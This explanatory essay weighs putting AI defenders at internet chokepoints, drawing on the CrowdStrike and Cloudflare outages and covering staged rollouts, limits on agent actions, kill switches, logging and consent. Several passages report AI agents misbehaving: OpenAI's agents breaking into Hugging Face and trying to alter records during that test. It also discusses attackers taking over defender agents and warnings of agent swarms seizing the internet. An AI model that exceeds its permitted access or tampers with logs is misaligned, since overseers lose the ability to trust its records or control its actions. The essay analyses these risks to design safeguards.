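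In May 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had finished the work, later than its original target of the end of March. A new tool, Snapstone, bundles changes to settings and releases them the same way as software. The team that owns a service decides beforehand which measurements would reveal a problem, how long to wait at each stage and what to do if a stage fails. Cloudflare says the oversized file of November 2025 would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it.

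Testing an update on a small share of computers first can greatly reduce the damage from a fault. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file of July 2024 to 1% of the affected computers and watched them for ten minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

CrowdStrike has since started releasing its detection files in stages. It also made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, so a missing value should no longer crash the computer. In 2025 it described a recovery feature that detects when a computer keeps crashing and puts the sensor into a safe mode. This complements rollback, because withdrawing a file can't help a computer that crashes before it connects to the internet.

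CrowdStrike's customers also gained more control over when new files arrive. A cautious hospital will want to be among the last to get each one. If every customer chose to wait, the early stages of a release would include too few computers to reveal a fault, and everyone would receive new detections late.

Cloudflare avoids this problem in Workers, a service that runs customers' programs, by releasing changes to free customers first. It has split the service into separate copies for different groups of customers. In one week it started more than 50 such releases. If the candle shop used Workers on a free plan, it would be testing changes for paying companies, but its owner is unlikely to notice or report a fault that Cloudflare's measurements miss.

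Some changes may still reach the whole network at once. Cloudflare writes that its internal changes to settings no longer do so "in most cases", but it doesn't list the exceptions. This statement doesn't cover rules that customers add, and the custom rules drafted by Cloudflare's vulnerability service may also reach the whole network at once. If one of those rules crashed a server, the other sites on that server would go down too.

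New WAF rules often start in log mode, and Cloudflare switches them to blocking once the records suggest that they won't turn away legitimate visitors. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025) includes a rule for Adobe's online-shop software that made this switch, and an emergency rule for Oracle's business software that blocked from the start. Log mode can reveal mistakes that cause no errors on the server, but the new rule doesn't protect the site until it starts blocking.

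Staging works best against faults that show quickly. Cloudflare detected each of its 2025 outages within about three minutes, whereas the flaw in Microsoft's email gateways went undetected for more than three months. Measurements of a network's health can also miss a rule that harms only a few sites. If a rule blocked patients whose surnames contain apostrophes, the network's overall error rate would barely change. A rule that wrongly exempted an attacker from inspection would cause no errors.

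### When the filter itself breaks

Even a small first stage includes real customers, so it matters what the software does with input it can't handle. Where possible, Cloudflare's systems now keep using the last working configuration, which the company calls failing stale. Where that isn't possible, Cloudflare has decided for each kind of failure whether to let traffic through (fail open) or block it (fail closed). The bot detector now fails open.

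Failing closed was clearly wrong for the bot detector in November 2025, because most site owners would much rather have let in bots for a few hours than lost their human visitors.

For a site running an unpatched copy of PHP on 21 October 2026, failing open would have been the wrong choice. An attacker could use an hour without the filter to install a back door that stays after the filter returns, which is worse than the few orders the candle shop might lose in an hour offline. Failing stale wouldn't have helped either if the server's saved rules dated from 2 a.m. that day, an hour before the PHP2Shell rules went live.

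An edge network could choose whether to fail open or closed for each site, because it can see which sites are under attack and which rules are stopping the attacks. A shop's site could then fail open on most days and fail closed while it depended on a virtual patch. Cloudflare describes a simpler arrangement in which it sets the behaviour for each product.

### Security software outside the Windows kernel

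Microsoft's main remedy for crashes like those of July 2024 is to let security products run outside the Windows kernel, where a fault would normally stop only the product. The platform for this became generally available in November 2026, and adoption has barely begun. A kernel driver helps a product start early and resist tampering, and a product that leaves the kernel completely has to rely on Windows for some of that.

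Microsoft took two other steps in 2025 that also help with products that still run in the kernel. It required security vendors in its antivirus partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results. It also introduced quick machine recovery, which lets a computer that can't start connect to Microsoft and download a fix. The feature could have spared technicians many visits in July 2024.

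None of these changes protects against a valid command given by mistake. If an AI defender mistook a hospital's backup program for ransomware, it could isolate every computer running the program just as easily from outside the kernel, and Windows would keep working normally on all of them.

### Limits on what the agent can do

The main protection against mistaken commands is to restrict which commands an agent can give. For *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) built a small system with such restrictions and tested it against a simulated attack, modelled on the ransomware group DarkSide, on a company network. One agent looked for computers in contact with the attacker's control server, and another looked for stolen data leaving the network.

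Each agent could search one read-only store of network records, with a cap on the number of searches and results. It then had to fill in a report with fixed fields, such as the address to block and whether it had confirmed an attack. Ordinary code checked that the report was complete and that the requested action was on the agent's permitted list. A separate program carried out the action only after the report passed these checks. The only action possible in these tests was a network block.

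The agents contained the attack in 13 of 18 trials. In four others, the model wrote an analysis but didn't put it in the required format, so the code's strict format check rejected the report and the attack continued. In the remaining trial, the agent decided that no action was necessary. Barbieri and colleagues didn't test prompt injection or measure how often the agents would block harmless traffic.

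A list of permitted actions limits the kinds of harm an agent can do, but it does much less to limit the amount. An agent that can only block addresses could still block the one that a hospital's doctors use to log in. Barbieri and colleagues propose rejecting any target that doesn't appear in the records the agent has seen, though their system checks this only after each trial. Rejecting such targets would stop an agent from blocking an address it had made up, but it would still let the agent block the doctors' address, which would be in the records.

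Vendors can limit which targets their agents act on, and how many. A hospital could list addresses that no agent may block, and a vendor could cap the number of computers its agents isolate. With a cap of 50 an hour across all customers, an attacker who took over the agents would need more than two years to isolate a million computers. But in a real outbreak that infected 5,000 computers in ten minutes, the same cap would let the agents isolate only 50 in the first hour. An attacker might also trigger false alarms to use up the cap before starting the real attack.

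Vendors can also make an agent's changes expire. If a block on an address ends after 30 minutes unless a person renews it, a mistaken block at the hospital ends even if nobody finds the cause. Expiry suits these blocks, though a patient attacker can wait for them to end. A fixed time limit doesn't suit virtual patches, because the candle shop would lose its protection even if its owner hadn't updated the software. A virtual patch should instead end once the vendor has checked that the server no longer has the flaw.

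Another way to limit an agent is to give it a single narrow job. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal to divide defence among agents that each handle one stage, so that each has fewer possible actions. An agent that only investigates, for example, would not need the power to isolate a laptop. But something has to coordinate the agents, and if the coordinator can direct all of them, an attacker would gain the most by controlling it.

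Permission to change a single router may give an agent influence over traffic well beyond it, because neighbouring networks can act on the routes that the router announces. On 22 January 2026, an automated error in Cloudflare's routing settings caused a router in Miami to announce internet routes that it should not have announced.

### Evidence, logs and the off switch

Separating evidence collection from the model's judgement prevents the model from searching only for records that support its first guess. Cloudflare's Managed Defense does this by gathering records through a fixed procedure before its agents receive them. However, a fixed procedure may miss an unusual record that a curious analyst would have looked for. Barbieri and colleagues let their agents choose their own searches, which makes them more flexible but less consistent. In both designs, the agents still read text that attackers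 may have written.

Logs help people find out what an agent did and why. Barbieri and colleagues' system saves the agent's searches, its exchanges with the model and the type of outcome, such as a badly formed report or a decision not to act. An engineer can use these logs to decide whether to change the instructions or the permitted actions. The software around the agent should write the logs and keep them where the agent can't change them, since some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter records during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A copy held by the customer would also help if an attacker took over the vendor. But logs don't prevent damage by themselves, and few people will read thousands of entries a day unless something has already gone wrong.

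To switch an agent off reliably, a vendor should cancel its credentials and block its tools, because an instruction to stop works only if the model obeys. The vendor's staff must also be able to do this during an outage. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, and in both 2025 outages this slowed engineers who needed those tools. It has since built backup ways into 18 important services, and more than 200 staff took part in a drill in April 2026. An attacker could also use these backup routes, so each needs its own strong protection.

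Vendors also need to test the switch on everything it might have to turn off. Cloudflare's December outage began when engineers used a killswitch on a type of rule that nobody had tried it on before.

Stopping the agent leaves its earlier changes in place. That is usually right for virtual patches, but the accountant's laptop would stay cut off until a person reconnected it. If an attacker had misled the agent for a week, some of that week's rules might be harmful too. The vendor needs a way to find all the changes an agent made in a given period and reverse the harmful ones while keeping the patches customers still need.

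### A second model or a second vendor

Running defenders on different models restores only part of the independence they lose by sharing one. If *n* equally accurate models make errors with correlation ρ, their average is about as reliable as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent models. Chen measured a correlation of 0.42 between different models on mathematics questions. At that correlation, two models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones and ten to about 2.1, and adding more could never raise the figure above 2.4. For repeated answers from one model, with a correlation of 0.80, the limit is 1.25.

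A second model is probably more useful for preventing wrong actions than for catching missed attacks. In the tests by Anand and colleagues, most false alarms came from only one or two of the five models. Requiring two models to agree before isolating a computer would prevent many of those mistakes, but an attack would get through whenever either model missed it. A vendor could require agreement for disruptive actions and let either model raise an alert for a person to examine.

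A model can also check work against a written rule, which requires less of its own judgement. Cloudflare uses AI to check all its code against a set of engineering rules, and any code that seems to break one gets an extra human review. One rule bans the programming shortcut that made the proxy stop in November 2025. Cloudflare believes these rules would have kept the faults that caused both outages out of its network, although its engineers wrote the rules with those faults in mind.

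Using two vendors reduces the risk of an outage but can increase the risk of a break-in. Suppose a hospital can switch its website between two edge networks, and each has a 1% chance of a serious outage on a given day. If the outages are independent, both networks will be down on one day in 10,000. But both hold certificates for the hospital's name and can decrypt its traffic, so an attacker needs to take over only one to read patients' passwords. If each has a 1% yearly chance of a takeover, the hospital's risk rises from 1% with one network to almost 2% with two.

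The hospital also has to keep two sets of rules up to date and practise switching between them, which the candle shop is unlikely to do. A large organisation can run one vendor's endpoint agent on half its computers and another vendor's on the rest. A bad update from one vendor should then leave half the computers working, but the organisation has to train its staff on both products.

### Human approval

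Requiring a person to approve each action can stop mistakes that the other measures miss, but approval often comes too late to stop an intruder. According to CrowdStrike's *Global Threat Report* (2026), criminal intruders take about 29 minutes on average to move from the first computer they enter to another. The fastest took 27 seconds, which is too little time for anyone to read an alert, judge it and get approval. Cloudflare promises that its Managed Defense staff will review each alert within 30 minutes. If they took the full 30 minutes, the average intruder would reach a second computer before anyone asked the customer to approve a response.

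The comparison is rough because Cloudflare's 30 minutes is a maximum and covers attacks on websites and networks, which may develop differently from the intrusions CrowdStrike measured. However, the real delay may be longer than these figures suggest, because the 30 minutes start only when an alert appears, while breakout time starts when the intruder gets in.

People also check machine recommendations less carefully than "approval" implies. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the right grade for 82% of scans when the suggestion was right, but for only 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

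People may also stop looking for problems that a machine hasn't flagged. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid responded to 97% of a set of events, while those whose aid failed to flag these events responded to only 59%, although their instruments showed what was happening.

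Security analysts may do better than the students, since they know that attackers try to deceive them. But they could have much less time for each decision than a radiologist. If an agent proposes 400 changes during an eight-hour shift and one analyst has to approve them all, the analyst has 72 seconds for each. That may be enough to notice a rule that blocks an entire country, but hardly enough to work out how a rule would affect a rare booking plug-in.

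Imperfect review is still worth having for actions that could do great harm. If a reviewer catches half of the faulty changes, half as many reach customers, provided the vendor doesn't cut back on testing because it trusts the reviewer. The vendor could measure how many faulty changes reviewers catch by occasionally inserting a faulty proposal and recording how often they reject it. It could also ask reviewers to judge the evidence before they see the model's recommendation, which would take longer but make it harder for them to simply agree with the model.

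Approval can come afterwards for actions that are easy to undo. An agent could isolate an accountant's laptop at once and ask an analyst to confirm within the hour. A mistake would interrupt the accountant's work, while waiting might let an intruder reach the rest of the firm. Wiping the laptop would need approval first, because rejecting it afterwards wouldn't bring the files back.

### How much freedom to allow

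Before language-model agents became common, Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) studied agents that learn by trial and error in simulated networks. CSET, the American research centre that took part in the study, described autonomous defence as a long-term ambition that was still years away. Language models have since made agents much more capable, so this forecast is a weak guide to what they can do now, and it did not settle which actions people should allow them to take.

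Anna Knack and Ant Burke, who co-wrote that study, later argued for "authorised bounds", limits that people set before an autonomous defender acts. The case for such limits is that people can examine them carefully once, but can't examine thousands of actions at the speed of an attack. The agent can respond in seconds within the limits, but needs permission for the rare and far-reaching actions that tests are least likely to have covered. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a policy paper from July 2026, takes a similar position and adds thresholds at which a person has to step in. However, attackers can learn where any such limits lie and choose methods that force the agent to wait for permission.

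The case for full autonomy is strongest where nobody can answer a request for permission. *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (2018) considers military vehicles that can't depend on a link to a distant security team. Soldiers nearby would probably lack the time or skill to defend the vehicles' computers, so human control would often be impossible. Kott's *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023) adds that malware could forge messages from the remote team. He accepts that an agent may damage a friendly computer, but wants to weigh that risk against the losses if the agent does nothing. Britain's defence ministry has funded similar research, and Frazer-Nash's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (2023) describes its aspiration as "Full Auto" defence.

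Civilian organisations are also short of experts, and TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, gives this shortage as one reason to develop more autonomous systems. The candle shop has no security staff. If an agent asked its owner for approval at three in the morning, the request would go unread while the attack continued. Asking a hurried analyst at the vendor might not be much better, since people often accept wrong suggestions.

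This is a good argument for letting an agent act freely on one machine, for example by isolating the accountant's laptop without asking, but a weak one for letting it change a managed rule for every customer. Kott's agent runs on the system it defends, so its worst mistake would probably disable one vehicle. An agent at a chokepoint could make the same mistake on millions of computers, and the vendor, unlike the soldiers, has experts on duty day and night.

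*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that 85.7% of the defensive systems it covered could take some actions on their own, compared with all of the offensive ones. The defensive systems were generally limited to lower-risk tasks, such as sorting alerts or following a predefined repair procedure.

### Staged rollout during an attack

A staged rollout limits the damage from a faulty rule by applying each new rule to a small share of customers first, but it also delays protection for everyone else when the rule is good. The harm from that delay depends on how many attacks arrive during it, and PHP2Shell shows how quickly that number can change.

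Suppose Cloudflare had released its PHP2Shell rules in stages, covering 1% of sites for the first half hour, 10% for the next half hour, 50% for the second hour and all sites after that. Prince gave only rough counts of the attempted attacks, so the calculation assumes 5,000 in the ten hours before the announcement, 30,000 in the 45 minutes after it and 300,000 in the first two hours. It also assumes the attempts were spread evenly across sites and over each period.

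If the rollout had begun at 03:02, when the real rules went live, the two-hour delay would have let about 720 attempts reach sites that didn't yet have them. If it had begun at the announcement, the same delay would have let about 185,000 through.

To compare this with the risk of an outage, suppose that one in 1,000 of these attempts leads to a break-in. Suppose also that the network serves a million sites and that a hurried rule has a one in 10,000 chance of taking down every site it reaches. Both probabilities are invented.

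| Rollout | Attempts on sites without the rule | Expected break-ins | Expected sites taken down by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere at once | practically none | practically none | 100 |
| Over two hours, from 03:02 | about 720 | about 1 | 1 |
| Over two hours, from the announcement | about 185,000 | about 185 | 1 |
| 1% for five minutes, then everyone, from the announcement | about 3,300 | about 3 | 1 |

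The last column assumes that the first stage reveals any fault. At 03:02, the slow rollout is clearly better, because it prevents 99 expected site outages and allows only about one extra break-in. After the announcement, it allows 185 extra break-ins, which most owners would consider worse than 99 sites going offline for a few hours. But the 100 in the first row averages 9,999 harmless rules and one that takes down a million sites at once, so a vendor has good reason to avoid an instant release even after the announcement.

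The five-minute stage keeps most of both benefits if the fault appears quickly. Cloudflare noticed both of its 2025 failures within about three minutes, so a stage of this length might have caught them. It wouldn't catch a rule that fails only under heavy load or on a rare kind of request, and it's too short to find most of the legitimate visitors a rule wrongly blocks.

A vendor has to choose how fast to roll out without knowing how dangerous the attack is. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen no successful attack by 22 October. If only one attempt in a million had worked, there would probably have been no break-ins even with the slow rollout after the announcement. But Germany's cyber agency had expected attackers to succeed much faster, and one security company built a working exploit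 in less than a day, so a vendor would have been right on 21 October to plan for the worse case.

AI could make this choice easier by producing rules earlier, when attacks are still rare and a long rollout adds little risk. According to Antipov (2026), in *Хакер уже внутри, но секреты ещё можно спасти*, Cloudflare began enforcing its real rules about nine hours before the flaws became public, which would have left plenty of time for the two-hour rollout. If an AI defender produced a rule just as quickly but the vendor skipped the rollout stages, customers would get protection slightly sooner but lose the main safeguard against a worldwide failure.

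More precise rules can also start blocking sooner. Cloudflare's PHP2Shell rules examined the server's reply along with the request, and Antipov explains that the reply helps distinguish failed attempts from successful ones. A rule that waits for the reply should block fewer legitimate visitors, so it needs less time in log mode, but it can't undo a command the attacker has already run.

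## When the protection outweighs the added risk

The staged rollout weighed break-ins against outages over two hours. Whether to put an AI defender at a chokepoint at all is a similar question, but it covers years and has to include the chance that an attacker takes the defender over. The comparison can be written as a formula:

yearly net gain = (owners × breach probability × share prevented × loss per breach) − (probability of each common failure × its total loss, added up over all kinds of common failure)

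Suppose a defender protects a million owners. Each has a 2% chance of a breach in any year, the defender prevents half of these breaches, and a breach costs $50,000 on average. The defender then prevents 10,000 breaches a year and saves $500 million.

Suppose there is a 20% chance each year of an outage that costs each of the million owners $500. That is $500 million per outage, or $100 million a year on average. Suppose also that there is a 0.1% chance each year of a takeover that costs each owner $200,000, four times as much as an ordinary breach because all the owners would need help at once. That is $200 billion per takeover, or $200 million a year on average. Subtracting both average losses leaves a net gain of $200 million a year.

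These figures are invented, but they show how much the net gain depends on the rarest event. If the chance of a takeover is 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the net gain falls to zero. The vendor would hardly notice the difference, because at either rate it would probably go decades without a takeover, and its customers would come out well ahead in nearly every year.

The formula also treats a steady loss of $200 million a year as equal to a one in 1,000 chance each year of losing $200 billion. Most people would consider the second worse, which is why they buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. A society might reasonably want the expected benefit of the protection to exceed the added risk by a clear margin before accepting that risk.

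### The inputs nobody has measured well

The share of breaches prevented is uncertain because nobody has compared similar sites with and without the protection, even for ordinary firewall rules. Evidence about AI is thinner. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington research organisation CSIS, argues for rapid deployment but acknowledges that the best results so far come from controlled tests and pilot projects. Some attacks may also move elsewhere, since a criminal who can't get into the candle shop may attack a shop without a filter.

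The cost of an outage depends on who the million owners are. Gizmodo reports that Delta Air Lines puts its loss from the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage at $550 million, though it saved $50 million on fuel. By Delta's estimate, then, one airline lost about as much in a single outage as all million owners do in the example.

The chance of a takeover is the hardest to estimate, and past experience can't show whether it is low enough to justify the defender. Suppose ten large vendors had each operated for 15 years without an attacker turning their defences against their customers. If the true risk were 0.1% per vendor per year, the defender in the example would benefit society on balance, and the vendors would have an 86% chance of such a clean record. If the risk were 1%, the defender would leave society $1.6 billion a year worse off on average, but the vendors would still have a 22% chance of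 the same record.

### Losses that grow faster than the number of owners

In the formula, doubling the number of owners a defender protects doubles both the benefit and the expected loss. Real losses from a failure that hits all the owners at once probably grow faster, because repairs take longer and customers have fewer working alternatives. A hospital that could cope without its website for a day might not cope if its bank and suppliers were offline too.

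Suppose the takeover loss per owner rises in proportion to the number of owners, starting from the example's $200,000 each for one million owners. With two million owners, the loss would be $400,000 each, or $800 billion in total. The average yearly loss from takeovers would be $800 million, equal to the savings after subtracting ordinary outages, so doubling the size of the defender would eliminate the net gain.

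Two separate defenders, each serving a million owners, would keep a combined gain of about $400 million, as long as one attacker couldn't take over both. This supports limiting how many owners depend on one vendor, even if every owner would choose the same one. The argument is much weaker if the vendors share a model or a supplier.

### Ordinary rules at the same chokepoint

The example compares an AI defender with no defence, which flatters the AI. The candle shop already gets managed rules, so a frontier model deserves credit only for the extra breaches it prevents and blame only for the risk it adds. With more invented figures for the same million owners, the choice might look like this:

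| Defence | Breaches prevented | Yearly chance of an outage | Yearly chance of a takeover | Yearly net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules | 40% | 10% | 0.05% | $250 million |
| AI drafts rules; people approve and stage them | 48% | 12% | 0.06% | $300 million |
| AI changes rules by itself | 50% | 20% | 0.1% | $200 million |

The AI that acts alone is the worst of the three choices, even though it prevents the most breaches and has a positive net gain. Compared with the ordinary rules, it adds $100 million of protection but $150 million of expected losses. It would have to prevent 60% of breaches to match the AI that only drafts rules.

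An autonomous defender's protection might outweigh the added risk if attacks became so fast that human approval usually came too late. That is already plausible when an intruder is moving between laptops, but less so for web application firewall (WAF) rules, because most attempts to exploit a new flaw tend to come after people have had time to write a rule.

### AI given directly to owners

Vendors could instead give AI tools to the owners, so that no single system could harm all of them. If these tools created no shared failures, they would need to prevent only 20% of breaches to match the autonomous AI's net gain of $200 million.

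A figure of 20% may well be achievable for organisations with security staff, but probably not for the candle shop. Aspen Digital (2026), part of the American policy organisation the Aspen Institute, warns that AI tools without people to check their findings produce "noise without signal". In May, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, of which 1,587 were confirmed as real and serious after checking. The shop's owner couldn't tell which findings mattered, and in the Dutch trial, merely emailing owners about an infection had no observable effect.

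Owners could get help from a local IT company that manages security for its clients. Broadcom's *Every Defender Deserves Frontier AI* (2026) expects such companies to deliver most of this protection to smaller organisations. Each would be a small chokepoint, with hundreds or thousands of customers. A takeover of one would do limited harm, but the company may be easier to break into than Cloudflare. If it runs Broadcom's software, it also still depends on Broadcom.

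### Repair of the software itself

Repairing a flaw is the best outcome, because it removes the need for a filter and protects owners whether or not they use an edge network. But repairs are slow. By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 of the serious flaws from its open-source search, and they had fixed 75, or 14%. They probably fixed more later, since Anthropic had announced the model only in early April. But several maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

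Owners then have to install the repair. Aspen Digital cites a median of 43 days to fully resolve a flaw on the US government's list of exploited flaws, up from 32. On average, attackers start using a flaw less than a day after it becomes public.

Repair and filtering complement each other in the short run, but over time good repair makes the AI defender less valuable. If better software cut the yearly chance of a breach from 2% to 1%, the defender in the first example would save only $250 million. The risks of outage and takeover would still cost $300 million, so the defender would do more harm than good, though its vendor probably would not disclose this.

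### Many local defenders

The most radical alternative is computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's proposal, in *The Internet needs an antibotty immune system, stat* (2026), to place AI defenders physically close to the hundreds of millions of embedded devices, such as old routers, that nobody can easily update. Within seconds of receiving details of a new flaw, the defenders would use it to break into neighbouring devices and protect them before an attacker arrived. He calls this inoculation and thinks that, unlike centralised security products, it could outrun worms.

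He also wants software to vary. A core part would follow a strict specification, and AI would generate many slightly different versions of the rest that also followed the specification. An attack that worked on one version would often fail on another. This addresses the weakness of monocultures more directly than adding a second vendor does, though the versions could still share any mistake in the specification.

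Local defenders would limit how far one failure spreads, but only if they were separate. If they all used the same model, they could all damage the same kind of router. They would also need a channel for announcing new flaws, and an attacker who forged an announcement could make every defender act on a harmless device. The idea has an unpromising precedent in the Welchia worm, which spread through Windows computers in August 2003. It removed another worm called Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch, but its traffic disrupted many networks.

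Splitting up the defence avoids the extra harm of everyone failing together, but it doesn't by itself reduce the average loss. A thousand defenders with 1,000 owners each, and a 0.1% chance of takeover each, would lose the same $200 million a year on average as one large defender. If the small defenders were less well guarded and had a 1% chance each, their average loss would be $2 billion a year. Madhavapeddy presents his ideas as speculative, and the research on software variety is easier to support than the uninvited break-ins.

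### The case for moving quickly

*A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter OpenAI published on 27 August 2026, argues that defenders have limited time. It predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months, threatening hospitals and water treatment plants. It asks security companies to make AI-powered defence usable for operators of essential services, and governments to fund those that lack staff or money. Where an operator can't patch a system safely, the letter recommends other controls, which would include virtual patches.

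The signatories are predicting that the probability of a breach, one of the terms in the formula, will soon rise. If it doubled to 4%, the defender in the example would save $1 billion a year, and the risk of takeover could reach 0.45% before it cancelled out the gain. Waiting for better evidence would also do more harm, because each year of delay would allow 20,000 breaches that the defender could have prevented. CircleID's *More Than 100 Organizations Call for Global Surge in AI-Assisted Cyber Defense* points out that the prediction is the signatories' own assessment, but it is plausible because flaws and attacks both increased sharply in 2026.

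The technology chief of Broadcom's security division criticises rivals for setting standards, such as detecting an intruder within minutes, that a school district or regional hospital can't meet. If only large companies get frontier AI, he expects "a class system that fails most of the businesses" on which everyone depends. This concern about fairness is the best argument for putting AI at chokepoints, since a candle shop will never run such a system itself. It also counts against the products now on sale, because the most capable ones are open mainly to large customers. His advice to automate patching "before you think you are ready" looks riskier since the November outages, some of which officials attributed to hurried patches.

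Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who is now a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has proposed a narrower plan. According to EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz proposes AI cyber defense for critical US operators*, she would concentrate on a few hundred operators and shared suppliers in power, banking, water, communications and hospitals. Some of their equipment stays in service for more than 20 years and can't be updated without risking an outage, but AI could protect it by writing firewall rules or changing settings.

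Neuberger's plan improves on a general rush by putting protection where a breach would do the most damage and by trying to make failures less harmful. Operators would have to show that they could run essential services by hand for 72 hours, and a later phase would test fixes on software copies of the equipment. If a shared outage cost each owner in the example $100 instead of $500, the net gain would rise by $80 million a year, even if the AI didn't improve. But a simultaneous failure of these operators would also do the most harm, so an AI supplier they shared would need much stronger safeguards than one that protects small shops.

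### The case for caution

Aspen Digital supports giving defenders AI but warns against depending on models that someone else can withdraw. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It finished the investigation with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. An owner whose defence sits at a chokepoint cannot switch models this way, because the owner controls neither the model nor the filter.

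Dependence can also grow unnoticed. Owners who trust the filter may put off updates, so the filter blocks more attacks each year and appears more valuable. Meanwhile, an outage becomes more dangerous because more sites behind the filter have unpatched flaws. The formula doesn't account for this increase in danger if it treats the harm from an outage as fixed.

Another group of critics thinks that familiar security measures can control most of the danger. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, who recommends monitoring agents, restricting their permissions and detecting unusual behaviour, though he accepts that this will make them slower and less capable. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to a warning by Anthropic's chief executive that a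 swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Martin calls it "not a credible warning" because it doesn't explain how the agents would persist or escape the police.

Since those remarks, GPT-6 Astra has broken into AISI's hardest simulated network, so the argument can no longer rest on the models being weak. But nobody was defending that network, so the argument can still rest on the controls. It supports AI defenders with narrow permissions and gives little support to ones that act freely. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, adds that the most capable models need specialised computers and couldn't copy themselves around the internet. This is less reassuring about a defender at a chokepoint, which could do great harm without copying itself.

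### What the advocates sell

Many of the letter's signatories sell the defences it recommends, among them Cloudflare, Akamai, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Broadcom. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the AI models. The letter suggests measuring progress by how many organisations have protection, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. These measures are sensible but omit how often the defences block the wrong people or cause an outage.

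Fear of AI already helps sell security products. Anthropic's Mythos made many companies worry about AI-powered attacks, and CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said "the Mythos moment" had convinced the mass market that AI needs security. CrowdStrike (2026) reported what he called the best quarter in its history, with annual recurring revenue of $5.84 billion. Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies that could benefit from Neuberger's plan.

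The critics also have interests. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who told Johnson that people were using cybersecurity as an excuse for predictions of doom, works for SentinelOne, which sells endpoint agents and signed the letter. Some signatories, including Citi, General Motors and Zurich Insurance, aren't security vendors, and a bank or an insurer mostly stands to gain from fewer breaches. Vendors' commercial interest is a good reason to ask them for failure rates before accepting their estimates of the benefit, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong.

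### Protection the owner didn't choose

The candle shop's owner agreed to Cloudflare's terms but never decided to switch on the rule that blocked PHP2Shell. Few owners would object, because the owner would almost certainly have wanted the rule and could turn it off, and waiting for an answer would have left the site exposed.

Consent is harder to assume when the action happens on the owner's computer. Delta complains in its lawsuit that CrowdStrike installed the faulty update "without its knowledge or consent", according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike replies that the subscription agreement authorised it to access and update Delta's systems, ch-aviation reports. Both could be partly right, since a customer can agree to updates in general without agreeing to one that skips testing. Consent to an AI defender's actions would be even harder to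 infer from a general agreement, because neither side could list in advance everything the agent might do.

Without an agreement, even a helpful repair may be illegal. Madhavapeddy describes a software maintainer who was able and willing to fix a flaw on millions of other people's devices, but a lawyer advised that doing so would be against the law.

Governments have got around this by asking a judge for permission. In early 2021 attackers used flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to plant web shells, small files that let them control a server remotely. Many owners failed to remove them. In April the US Justice Department announced that a federal court in Texas had authorised the FBI to enter hundreds of privately owned servers, copy the web shells and delete them. The FBI did so without asking the owners first and tried to notify them afterwards. It didn't patch the flaws or search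 for other malware.

A judge reviewed the FBI's operation, which was limited to one kind of file and one kind of action. An AI defender usually lacks these safeguards. A court could hardly review every WAF rule, but vendors could copy the principle that more intrusive actions need more specific permission. Blocking a known attack could be on by default, isolating a laptop could require the customer to opt in explicitly, and logging in to the shop's server to rewrite its code could require permission each time.

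A customer's consent does not cover the people who depend on that customer. A hospital can accept the risk of an AI defender, but its patients have no say, and they may suffer most if the defender blocks the hospital's traffic.

### Who paid for the CrowdStrike outage

Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike, filed in October 2024, is the closest existing test of whether a vendor must pay for a bad defensive change. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence, computer trespass and, more narrowly, fraud. The judge cited Delta's argument that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error, according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). CrowdStrike's lawyer expects Delta to lose or to receive at most "single-digit millions of dollars". The two sides were still gathering evidence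 when CrowdStrike (2026) filed its accounts for the quarter to April.

The ruling only lets Delta try to prove its claims. If Delta wins, vendors could no longer rely on their contracts to cap losses from a change they had recklessly failed to test. A vendor that let an AI defender release rules without a staged rollout would find it hard to argue that it had taken ordinary care.

Airline passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, have done worse in court. A federal court dismissed their claims in June 2025 because a law that deregulated the airlines overrides them (Bloomberg Tax, *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*, 2025). An appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026, and the passengers asked the full court to reconsider (Chiem, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*, 2026).

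Insurance moved some of the loss to other companies. United Airlines says all its cyber insurers paid their share of its claim except Homesite, which refused to pay $5 million, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that Homesite argues third parties had already fully compensated the airline. A candle shop is much less likely to have such insurance or to be able to afford a lawsuit over it.

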